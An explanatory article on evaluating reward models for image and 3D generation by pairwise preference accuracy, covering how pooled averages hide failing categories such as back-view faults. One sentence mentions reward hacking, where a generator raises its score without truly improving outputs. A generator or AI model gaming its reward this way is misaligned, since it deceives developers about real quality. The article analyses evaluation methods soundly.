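# Pairwise preference accuracy as a test of reward models for text-to-image and text-to-3D generation

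## Reward models, preference pairs and the accuracy score

A reward model is a program that scores a generator's output, such as an image or a 3D object, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers of text-to-image and text-to-3D systems use one when asking people would be too slow or expensive. To test it, they usually run it on pairs of outputs that people have already compared and count how often it gives the preferred output the higher score.

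Suppose someone types the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" and a generator returns two images. Image A shows the cube on the sphere. Image B has nicer light and a richer background, but it shows the sphere on the cube. A human annotator picks A. The prompt, the two images and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. A reward model scores A 1.3 and B 0.4, which matches the annotator's choice, so the pair counts as correct. It would count as an error if the scores were reversed. Pairwise preference accuracy is the share of correct pairs in a test set.

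### What reward models are for

Human evaluation remains the standard for judging generated images, according to *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), but labour costs limit it and it scales badly. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) lists the tasks that reward models do instead: ranking candidates, selecting the best of N, filtering data, fine-tuning generators and evaluating them automatically.

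A developer can compare generators by running them on the same prompts and ranking them by average score. Xu and colleagues did this with six generators, and their reward model gave the same order as their own manual rankings. A developer can also filter outputs or training images by discarding those that score below a threshold. In best-of-N selection, the generator makes N images x₁ to x_N for a prompt c, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward r(xᵢ, c).

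Training changes the generator itself. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator has drifted from its original version. The penalty is partly meant to limit reward hacking, where the score rises but the images do not get better by human judgement.

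Errors in the score affect these uses differently. When a developer averages scores over a thousand images, errors on single images can cancel out. Best-of-N selection and training both favour outputs with high scores, including some that score highly because the reward model overrates them.

### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two images is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each output a reward r and sets

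P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give a probability of one half. In the example above, the difference is 0.9, which gives A a 71% chance of winning.

Training uses the same formula. The loss for each pair is −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss small. Since the annotator chose A, the loss for the example pair is 0.34. If the model had put B ahead by 0.9, the loss would have been 1.24. One ranking can supply several pairs. Annotators for ImageReward ranked between four and nine images for each prompt, and a ranking of k images without ties yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Later models keep this basic method but change parts of it. For example, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces each single score with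 a bell curve.

A model trained this way takes a prompt and one image and returns a score, so two images can be compared by subtracting one score from the other. Other models take both images at once and output which is better. Kao and colleagues used vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, as judges in both ways. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses pairwise judgments as the training signal for a generator.

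Scoring images individually is more convenient than comparing them in pairs. Scoring N images takes N evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2. A model that compares images can also produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is impossible with scores. Its verdict may also depend on which image comes first. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had to correct for this position bias when they tested such models as judges of graphic design.

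Comparison is closer to what annotators do, though. *Z-Reward* (2026) notes that its annotators could look at other candidates for the same prompt while they adjusted their scores, but a scoring model in use sees only one image. Pairwise accuracy works for both scoring and comparison models because it only requires knowing which output in each pair the model prefers.

### The definition, its floor and its ceiling

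Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a formal definition. They state it for text, but nothing changes if the outputs are images or 3D objects. Let S be a set of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻. Then

acc(r) = (1/|S|) · Σ ( 1[r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)] + ½ · 1[r(x, y⁺) = r(x, y⁻)] ),

where 1[·] equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. A correct ranking earns a full point, a tie earns half a point and a wrong ranking earns nothing. A model with two pairs right, one tied and one wrong has an accuracy of 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

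With half a point for each tie, a model that gives every output the same score gets 50%, which is also the average for random guessing. *EditScore* (2025), which covers reward models for image editing, counts a pair as correct only if the preferred output scores strictly higher, so the same model would get zero. The choice of rule hardly matters for models with finely graded scores, which rarely tie, but it can matter a good deal for a judge that scores in whole numbers from one to five.

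Random guessing scores 50%, so a score of 65% is less impressive than it sounds. Nobody can expect a reward model to score 100%, because people disagree about which output in a pair is better.

If 70% of people prefer output A to output B, and the test label comes from one person picked at random, a model can match the label at most 70% of the time, by choosing A. Two people picked at random agree with each other only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that learns the majority preference can therefore match the labels more often than people agree with each other.

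*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on its test set, one annotator matched another 78.1% of the time and matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The paper's model reached 83.3%, between these two figures.

The ceiling also depends on which pairs are chosen. Wu and colleagues broke down annotator agreement by which two generators had made the images. Agreement was 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against its similar successor, 2.0, and 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against the much weaker GLIDE. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without its human reference, since 70% would be respectable on the first kind of pair and bad on the second. Subject matter also affects the ceiling. For graphic design, Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling set by a single professional designer at 74.1%, and the best model they trained reached 61.1%.

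### How the measure became standard

Three reward models from the spring of 2023 set the pattern for text-to-image work. They have since been superseded, but their test sets and reporting conventions are still used.

ImageReward came first. Xu and colleagues collected 136,892 compared pairs on 8,878 prompts written by real users, and trained the model on them with the loss above. It reached 65.1% accuracy on 6,399 held-out comparisons, while older scorers that measure how well an image matches its caption, or how attractive it looks, got between 54.8% and 57.8%. The annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time.

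PickScore followed within weeks, in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). They built a web application where people generated images for their own purposes and picked the one they liked better, or declared a tie. They trained PickScore on 583,747 of these choices. Because the human label can also be a tie, their accuracy score treats ties differently. A prediction scores one point if it matches the label, and half a point if either the label or the prediction, but not both, is a tie. A model predicts a tie when its probabilities for the two images differ by less than a threshold, which Kirstain and colleagues tuned separately for each model.

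Under this rule, chance is no longer 50%. The reported scores are 56.8% for random guessing, 68.0% for human experts and 70.5% for PickScore. A model that called every pair a tie would score 56.8% if about 14% of the labels were ties, so tied labels alone may explain the extra 6.8 points over 50%.

The Pick-a-Pic paper calls PickScore's result superhuman, which is too strong. The experts were friends and colleagues who, as the paper stresses, did not know what the original user had in mind. The test set had only 500 examples, so each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, and PickScore's lead over the experts is two and a half.

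HPS v2, the model of Wu and colleagues, drew on 798,090 choices by 57 hired annotators, who compared images from nine generators as well as real photographs. It scored 83.3% on its own test set, far above the other two models' scores on theirs, but most of that gap comes from the difference in test sets. On ImageReward's test set, HPS v2 scored 65.7%, barely ahead of ImageReward itself. The 83.3% is probably also slightly inflated, because the team chose HPS v2's training settings by their accuracy on its own test set.

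| Reward model | Test set | Accuracy | Random guessing | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | ImageReward, 6,399 comparisons | 65.1% | 50% | 65.3%, one annotator against another |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic, 500 examples with ties | 70.5% | 56.8% | 68.0%, experts against the original user |
| HPS v2 | HPD v2, 400 groups of images | 83.3% | 50% | 78.1%, one annotator against another |

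The loss functions are more alike than they appear in the papers. PickScore and HPS v2 minimise the KL divergence between the human label and a softmax over the two scores, in which the probability that A is preferred is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). This equals σ(r(A) − r(B)). When one image is labelled the clear winner, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that image's predicted probability, which is again the Bradley–Terry loss.

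The measure is still in regular use. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to 54,170 pairs from four datasets, including ImageReward's and HPD v2. Accuracy on the ImageReward test set has improved slowly. Su and colleagues report 66.8% for HPSv3, less than two percentage points above the original ImageReward model from 2023.

Pairwise accuracy became popular because, once people have labelled the pairs, anyone can test a new model on them in an afternoon without more annotators.

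Pairwise accuracy also doesn't require reward models to score on a common scale. ImageReward's average scores for the six generators run from about −1.2 to 0.3, while HPS v2 gives typical generators values between 23 and 28. These numbers can't be compared directly, but both models rank the outputs within each pair. Stretching or shifting a model's scores doesn't change its accuracy, because the order within each pair stays the same.

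Finally, pairwise accuracy matches what the training procedure optimises. Every misranked pair adds at least ln 2, about 0.69, to the total loss, so the share of misranked pairs cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. A low enough average loss therefore guarantees high accuracy. The match is not perfect, because the loss depends on the size of the gap between two scores and accuracy depends only on its sign. If a model scores an obviously broken image above a good one, accuracy counts one error whether the gap is small or large.

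### Judging a 3D object

A 3D object looks different from different viewpoints, so evaluators judge it from rendered images. A renderer is a program that computes the picture a camera would take from a chosen position. Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023), in *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, write rendering as x = g(φ, v), where φ describes the object, v is the camera's viewpoint, g is the renderer and x is the resulting image. Annotators look at several of these images or at a video of the object turning. Reward models for 3D, such as Reward3D, also take a set of rendered views.

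The choice of views can decide which of two 3D objects wins a comparison. For example, one corgi might have beautiful fur but a second face on the back of its head, while another is plainer but has a normal head. The first wins when judged from the front but loses when judged from behind, where the extra face is visible.

The second face is an instance of the Janus problem, in which a front feature, typically a face, reappears on other sides of the object. The name comes from the Roman god with two faces. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance*, found the problem in 75% to 80% of the outputs of three well-known methods, all running on an early version of Stable Diffusion. Those rates are little evidence about generators that work differently.

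These text-to-3D methods rely on a text-to-image model because 3D training data is scarce. DreamFusion introduced the procedure. It starts with a rough 3D shape, renders it from a random viewpoint, adds noise to the picture, and uses a frozen image model to estimate the clean picture. The optimiser then changes the object to reduce the difference between the render and this estimate. The loop repeats from many viewpoints until the renders from all of them closely match the image model's estimates.

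When the camera is behind the corgi, the estimate should show the back of its head. Photographs on the web mostly show dogs from the front, however, so the image model tends to produce a face, and the optimiser adds one. Adding "back view" to the prompt only partly helps. Armandpour and colleagues give the example of a peacock. Given a prompt for its back, the image model produces the front, which dominates the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the word "back" falls as the rest of the prompt grows, so longer prompts make the problem worse.

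Two papers offer evidence for this account. The 2024 paper reports mostly front views among 6,762 images from LAION-2B, a large web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. A follow-up, *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), found the same skew in 10,000 images. It also reports that front views dominated the image model's estimates during 3D optimisation even when the cameras were spread evenly around the object, so better camera placement alone will not fix the fault.

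The sorting is the weak point because both papers relied on CLIP, an image-text model that also learned from web images and may label too many images as front views. The 2026 paper describes its count as preliminary and says its derivation is not a proof. The 2024 paper offers firmer support because it tested an intervention. When the team strengthened the viewpoint words and skipped updates whose estimate did not match the intended view, the Janus rate fell from 80% to 30% in one method and to 35% in the other two. The team also split each prompt into stages, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the viewpoint corrections, but it is large and in the expected direction.

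This fault is hard to detect with a reward model that scores one rendered image at a time, because the model's input contains the prompt and the image but usually not the camera angle. If a generated corgi has a second face at the back, the view from behind is still a good picture of a corgi. The error shows only when the front and back views are compared.

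## The arithmetic by which one average hides a failing category

A reward model that fails to detect a second face on the back of a corgi's head will misrank pairs in which that face decides the winner. How much this lowers its accuracy depends on how many such pairs the test set contains. Pooled accuracy, the usual figure, counts all test pairs together. Grouping the pairs by a shared property gives a separate accuracy for each category.

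Consider an invented test set of 1,000 pairs of 3D objects. In each pair, annotators rejected one object because of a particular fault, and someone recorded which view shows it. A reward model gets these results:

| View showing the deciding fault | Pairs | Category accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 600 | 95% | 570 | 30 |
| Side | 250 | 88% | 220 | 30 |
| Back | 100 | 45% | 45 | 55 |
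| Top | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 86.0% | 860 | 140 |

The model's pooled accuracy is 86.0%, but it does no better than a coin toss when the fault is at the back or on top. Those pairs make up 15% of the test set and account for 80 of the 140 errors. A second model that scored 86% in every category would have the same pooled accuracy, so a developer who saw only that figure could not tell the two apart.

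### The weighted average and its limit

If a test set has n pairs and category c holds a share w_c of them, the model ranks n · w_c · a_c pairs correctly in that category, where a_c is the category accuracy. Adding up the categories and dividing by n gives the pooled accuracy A:

A = Σ w_c a_c.

In the example, weighting each category's accuracy by its share of the pairs gives an overall accuracy of 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.86. This calculation requires every pair to belong to exactly one category, and it also works when ties earn half a point.

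Pooled accuracy therefore lies between the lowest and the highest category accuracy, and each category affects it in proportion to its size. One extra percentage point on the front pairs raises A as much as six extra points on the back pairs. A developer who tunes a model for pooled accuracy has little reason to improve its accuracy on the back pairs.

Now suppose the model gets every pair in category k wrong. It can still reach A = 1 − w_k by getting all the others right. So a category can fail completely whenever its share of the pairs is at most 1 − A. At 86%, that means any category with up to 14% of the pairs. Larger categories have a floor. Errors make up 1 − A of all pairs, and in the worst case they all fall in category k, so

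a_k ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/w_k.

Accuracy must be at least 44% on the side pairs and at least about 77% on the front pairs. It could be zero on either the back or the top pairs, but not on both, because together they make up 15% of all pairs.

A lower pooled accuracy can hide a larger failing category. ImageReward scores 65.1% on its own test set. It could get that score while misranking every pair in a category with 34.9% of the comparisons, or while guessing at random on nearly 70% of them, if it ranked all the other pairs correctly.

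These extreme cases require perfect accuracy in every other category, which is unrealistic because annotators disagree. If noisy labels cap accuracy at h in every category, a category that fails completely can make up at most 1 − A/h of the pairs, where A is overall accuracy. When A is 86%, lowering h from 100% to 90% reduces that maximum from 14% to 4.4%, although a category in which the model only guesses could still make up 10%.

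Real test sets often have categories of very different sizes. RewardBench, a benchmark for text reward models, has 2,977 pairs, of which 1,431 concern safety and 350 ordinary chat, according to *RightDiff* (2026). Pooling them would give safety four times the weight of chat, and the official protocol avoids this by reporting each subset separately. For 3D generation, *3DGen-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 510 text prompts, of which 290 describe a single object and only 43 specify a number of objects, such as three apples. If each prompt supplied equally many pairs, a scorer could misrank every pair with an explicit number and still reach 91.6% accuracy by ranking all the others correctly.

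### Hidden stratification and worst groups

Two papers from autumn 2019 brought this concern into machine learning, one through medical images and the other through training methods.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, so a model can have a good average on the label and still miss one type. The team re-examined a model that had detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures in X-rays, but 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. By the floor formula, the overall rate meant that detection could not have fallen below about 85% for cervical fractures, but the floor for subtle fractures was only 68%.

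Their chest X-ray results were more worrying. The team measured the AUC of a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. AUC is the probability that a random X-ray with the condition scores higher than a random X-ray without it, with ties counted as half. This makes it a pairwise accuracy, as *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) notes. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Weighting the two groups 80/20 would give 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the three values probably rest on somewhat different comparisons.

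The failing category is sometimes a large one. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the AUC was 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, but joint disease is subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal.

The longer version of the paper, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), added a controlled experiment. It used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses of equal size. The team removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, then trained a network on the broad classes. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on dolphins but by only 4 on all marine mammals. Dolphins are a fifth of that class, so their decline accounts for 2.8 of the 4 points.

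Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this issue in training in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using images in which they had pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network can classify most of these images correctly from the background alone.

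The team balanced the backgrounds in the test set so that they could measure accuracy on the rare combinations properly. They then computed accuracy for each of the four groups and averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of the training data. The average was 97.3%, while accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. The network could even have misclassified every waterbird on land and still averaged 97.3%, because that group made up 1.2% of the training data and the average allowed for 2.7% errors.

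In another example from the same paper, the model with the higher average accuracy is the one most people would reject. The task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the rarest group was blond men. With a strong penalty against overfitting, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 95.8% on average and 37.8% in the worst group. Training that minimised the loss of the worst group gave 93.5% and 86.7%. The first network is therefore 2.3 points better on average but about 49 points worse in its worst group.

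Both teams studied classifiers, so the gaps they found are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in reward models. The identity also applies to reward models, because it holds for any average of right and wrong answers.

### Changing the mix of pairs

A pooled accuracy describes a model and a mix of pairs together. Suppose a studio wants to choose between generated animals that usually look fine from the front and go wrong elsewhere. Its pairs might be 20% front, 20% side, 40% back and 20% top. With the same four category accuracies as before, the reward model in the invented example scores

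0.20 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.88 + 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 64.6%.

The model has not changed, but its accuracy is 21 points lower. The macro average, which weights the four categories equally, would be 69.5%.

This calculation assumes that category accuracies stay the same when the mix changes. They may not, because each is an average over different kinds of pair. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports an example from the bird task. One training method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but that accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of images inside the minority groups changed. Accuracy on back-view pairs could also vary by kind, for example between animals with a second face and chairs with a missing leg.

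The mix matters less when two reward models take the same test. Their categories then have the same weights, so the difference between their pooled accuracies is

A₁ − A₂ = Σ w_c (a₁c − a₂c).

If model 1 is better in every category, every term in the sum is positive, and model 1 must also be better overall.

When each model wins some categories, which one has the higher average depends on how the categories are weighted. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Learning Multi-Dimensional Quality Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation*, give an example, though with generators instead of reward models. Their benchmark, MATE-3D, has eight prompt categories with 20 prompts each, and people scored the results from 0 to 10. The generator 3DTopia averaged 5.06 on basic single objects, against 4.15 for Consistent3D. On prompts where objects interact, 3DTopia averaged 2.80 against 3.64.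 With all eight categories weighted equally, their averages are almost equal, at 4.05 and 4.08. A benchmark with a larger share of basic single-object prompts would have put 3DTopia ahead.

When two models are tested on different sets, the one that is better in every category can still have the lower pooled accuracy. In another invented example, model P is 90% accurate on front pairs and 50% on back pairs, and its developers test it on a set with 80% front pairs. Its pooled accuracy is 82%. Model Q is 92% accurate on front pairs and 60% on back pairs, but its developers use a set with only 30% front pairs, so its pooled accuracy is 69.6%, about 12 points below P's.

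Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the example of early Covid-19 data, in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall but higher in China within every age group. Such a reversal requires the two populations to have different age mixes. The entry also cites simulations in which reversals arose in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That low rate is only slightly reassuring when comparing published reward-model accuracies, because the test sets differ in prompts, generators and annotators by design.

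The mix of categories can also differ between judges given the same test set. If an evaluator discards the pairs on which a vision-language judge gives an unreadable answer, each judge is scored on its own selection of pairs. A judge that wins every category is then no longer guaranteed the higher average.

### Categories, quality dimensions and views

A benchmark can report several scores for a reward model without separating the pairs on which the model fails, if the scores come from different questions about the same pairs.

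A quality dimension is a question about each pair, such as which object has the better texture. A category is a group of pairs. For MATE-3D, Zhang and colleagues used both. They divided the objects into eight prompt categories, and 21 people scored every object on geometry, texture, overall quality and how well it matched the prompt. For the prompt "A plastic spoon and a ceramic cup", one generator produced only a cup. The object scored low on matching the prompt, although the cup's geometry was good.

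In the 1,000-pair example, asking about geometry and texture separately would give two accuracies. Each would still average over 600 front pairs and 100 back pairs, so a failure on the back pairs could stay hidden in both.

A dimension can also combine faults that a developer would want to measure separately. Voters in 3DGen-Bench answer five questions about each pair, and the one on geometry plausibility covers the Janus problem, in which an object has a second face, as well as floating fragments and noisy geometry. A reward model might detect floating fragments reliably but miss second faces, and its accuracy on geometry plausibility would be a weighted average of its accuracy on each fault.

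A pair of 3D objects belongs to the back category only if someone records that the fault that decided the preference is visible from the back. Rendering both views does not sort pairs into front and back categories, because every object has a front and a back. For each question, voters in 3DGen-Bench choose one of the two objects, "Tie" or "Both bad", so their votes do not record where a fault is.

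Annotators who record a fault's location need a rule for objects with several faults. If a corgi has patchy fur on its chest and a second face behind, the annotator has to indicate which fault made it lose the comparison. Rough labels may still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their hair-colour experiment, replacing gender with lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender itself and 37.8% with ordinary training.

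### Averaging scores over views

A reward model for 3D objects can also lose the fault before anyone computes its accuracy. Suppose it scores four rendered views separately and averages them. These numbers are invented:

| Object | Front | Left | Right | Back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi with a face on every side | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct corgi | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.675 |

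The faulty corgi has a clearly higher average score than the correct one, because the back of a real corgi's head makes a dull picture and scores only 0.50. An object can therefore get a higher average by repeating its most attractive side.

Combining the scores differently does not help. The lowest score is 0.80 for the faulty corgi and 0.50 for the correct one, and the highest is 0.80 for both. The faulty corgi scores at least as high from every direction, so it cannot lose under any rule that rewards higher view scores. The model needs to process the views together or receive the camera angle as input.

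Even a model that detects the extra face may not penalise it enough. Suppose the model takes the camera angle into account and lowers only the back view's score for the faulty corgi. That score must fall below 0.30 for the correct corgi to win, because at 0.30 the faulty corgi's average equals the correct one's: (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.30)/4 = 0.675. At 0.35, the back view scores far below the others, but the faulty corgi still wins. With more views, each one has less influence on the average.

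The scoring model from 3DGen-Bench also takes renderings from four views. Averaging is a weakness only if the fault that decides the preference affects few views or if the model scores each view separately. A misshapen body that looks wrong from every direction lowers all four scores and therefore the average.

### What else the count leaves out

Category accuracies solve the problem of unequal shares, but they don't measure how much worse the wrongly chosen output is. Suppose two reward models each make 14 errors in 100 pairs. On a ten-point scale of human judgement, the output chosen in each error is worse than the alternative by 0.2 points for the first model and 5 points for the second. Both models have 86% accuracy, but the average loss per choice is 0.028 points for the first and 0.70 for the second.

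*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the share of misranked pairs alone does not give a limit on the expected loss of true reward that holds for every problem. This is a worst-case result, so accuracy may still be usefully related to loss in practice.

Test sets also tend to leave out difficult pairs. *Gen3DEval* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.88 on pairs of 3D objects that people compared by appearance, after a filter removed the ambiguous ones. Filtering is reasonable for testing clear judgements, but it raises the score. For example, a model that scores 88% on 700 clear pairs and 55% on 300 unclear ones would score 78.1% on the full set.

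Removing pairs that annotators disagree on can also change the mix of categories in a test. If annotators disagree more about faults they see only briefly as an object turns, this filter removes more back-view pairs than front-view ones. A test that requires a winner also excludes pairs that voters label "Both bad". If every generator tends to put a second face on dogs, many dog pairs may get that label, and the test will exclude the fault where it is most common.

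When one generator is much better than the other, a reward model can often pick the winner by recognising the better generator's style. Suppose half the pairs compare a strong generator with a weak one, and the strong one wins 90% of the time. The other half compare two outputs from the same generator. A model that recognises only the generator gets 90% on the first half and 50% on the second, so its pooled accuracy is 70%. The model would be useless for best-of-N selection, where all the candidates come from the same generator.

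*V₀* (2026) describes the same shortcut in predicting whether a language model will answer a question correctly. A predictor based only on which of two language models is stronger has high pairwise accuracy when both are given the same question, but it does no better than chance at predicting which questions a single model will get right.

Text benchmarks show how much the difficulty of the pairs can affect accuracy. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick out the better of two formal mathematical proofs. When the faulty proof contains inserted Python code, most of the leading language models and specialised judges score 94–100%, because they only have to notice the wrong programming language. For two other kinds of error, the best model scores 60% and 50%. A model must pick the better proof in both presentation orders to be marked correct, so random guessing would score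 about 25%. RM-Bench sorts its pairs into easy, normal and hard, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that reward models that output a single score are often substantially less accurate on the hard pairs than on the easy ones.

Finally, a count of errors does not show whether they follow a pattern. Averaging over many images cancels random errors, but it does not cancel a reward model's consistent preference for dogs with two faces. Best-of-N selection with that model will keep choosing these dogs whenever they appear among the candidates.

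If the categories are known, shuffling their labels is a simple way to check whether the differences between them are due to chance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with CIFAR-100, where some subclasses scored more than 30 points below their broad class. When they reassigned the subclass labels at random within each broad class, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of the original spread was systematic. In the 1,000-pair example, a random group of 100 pairs would contain about 86 correct ones, give or take three or four, while the back category has 45. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, and a confidence interval for the category would lead to the same conclusion.

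Shuffling cannot find a category that nobody has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard medical practice of splitting test data by recorded attributes has the same limitation. An alternative is to group images automatically by the features the network computes. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of those in the high-error group had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. But on the bone and joint X-rays, the method failed to separate the known subclasses. One possible reason, given in the 2026 paper, is that training makes networks ignore variation that does not help with the task, so the features may no longer contain the property that defines the failing group.

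A radiologist found the chest-drain problem in a simpler way, by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. The equivalent for a 3D reward model would be to take the pairs it misranked, turn each object around and look for recurring faults.

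## Accuracy on human-labelled image pairs, split by category

Examining a reward model's mistakes requires pairs with known winners, and for images, human annotators usually pick the winners. Category accuracy measures how often the model agrees with people on the pairs chosen for the dataset. It gives little information about faults that rarely appear in those pairs.

Some categories are very rare. For *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 31,835 image pairs to train a reward model and used a language model to tag the prompts. People appeared in 46% of the prompts, while 3.9% involved counting and 0.6% involved rendering Chinese text, even though the team had added prompts for scarce categories. A test set of 1,000 pairs with the same mix would have about 39 counting pairs and six with Chinese text. An accuracy of 70% on 39 pairs has a standard error of about seven percentage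 points, and on six pairs each error lowers accuracy by 17 points.

### One reward model on seven test sets

Ma and colleagues tested HPSv3 on four sets of image pairs, and Kan and colleagues tested it on three more:

| Test set | HPSv3's accuracy | Training pairs from the same dataset | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | 85.4% | 250,000 | Ma and colleagues |
| HPD v3 | 76.9% | 652,000 | Ma and colleagues |
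| Pick-a-Pic | 72.8% | 350,000 | Ma and colleagues |
| ImageReward | 66.8% | 120,000 | Ma and colleagues |
| GenAI-Bench-Verified | 81.0% | none | Kan and colleagues |
| GenAI-Bench | 70.9% | none | Kan and colleagues |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image | 60.2% | none | Kan and colleagues |

Ma and colleagues built the HPD v3 dataset for the model. GenAI-Bench has about 1,700 pairs, and its "Verified" version keeps only pairs whose labels three experts confirmed.

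The same model scores from 60.2% to 85.4%. Some of this range comes from how clear-cut the pairs are, and some from the training data. Ma and colleagues also trained the model on one older dataset at a time, and each dataset gave the best result on its own test set. On Pick-a-Pic's test pairs, the version trained on Pick-a-Pic scored 70.6%, while the versions trained on HPD v2 and on ImageReward both scored 64.4%. On the other two test sets, the advantage was about two to five points. A reward model therefore learns something about a particular dataset's prompts, generators and annotators that helps less on other datasets.

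All seven figures are accuracies pooled across categories. Ma and colleagues sort their prompts into 12 categories and chart how consistently annotators decided in each one. A category test would compare this human consistency with HPSv3's accuracy in each of the same categories.

### Accuracy by source of the prompts

Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark from late 2025, allows this kind of breakdown. Its 1,000 text-to-image pairs use prompts from five existing benchmarks and images from eight generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. For each pair, three annotators rated both images on how well they followed the prompt and on technical quality, then gave an overall preference. If an annotator was unsure or had only a negligible preference, the vote counted as a tie. The majority vote decided the label.

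Reviewers at the annotation company then rechecked disagreements and corrected judgments they considered wrong. This should remove careless errors, but the three votes are no longer independent, so agreement between them would overstate how much people agree on these pairs.

These are the results for four of the strongest judges, all of them general-purpose models that accept images:

| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
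|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalMuse | 390 | 74.5% | 69.6% | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| OneIG-Bench | 278 | 74.5% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| R2I-Bench | 128 | 72.7% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 66.8% |
| RealUnify | 93 | 80.1% | 77.4% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
| WISE | 111 | 71.2% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 58.6% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 74.4% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 65.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have the same pooled accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does better on EvalMuse, the largest group, and GPT-5 does better on WISE, whose prompts draw on world knowledge. With the five groups weighted equally, GPT-5's accuracy is 71.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 70.5%. In its worst category, GPT-5 has an accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 61.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

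The groups are too small to support firm conclusions about these differences. WISE has 111 pairs, so each judge's accuracy on it has a standard error of more than four points, and the gap between the two judges there could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy ranges from 71.2% to 80.1% across the groups, and chance would often produce a spread that wide. Chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-4.1's 17-point spread. Of the 16 judges tested, 12 had their lowest accuracy on WISE, which suggests that its pairs are difficult for judges in general.

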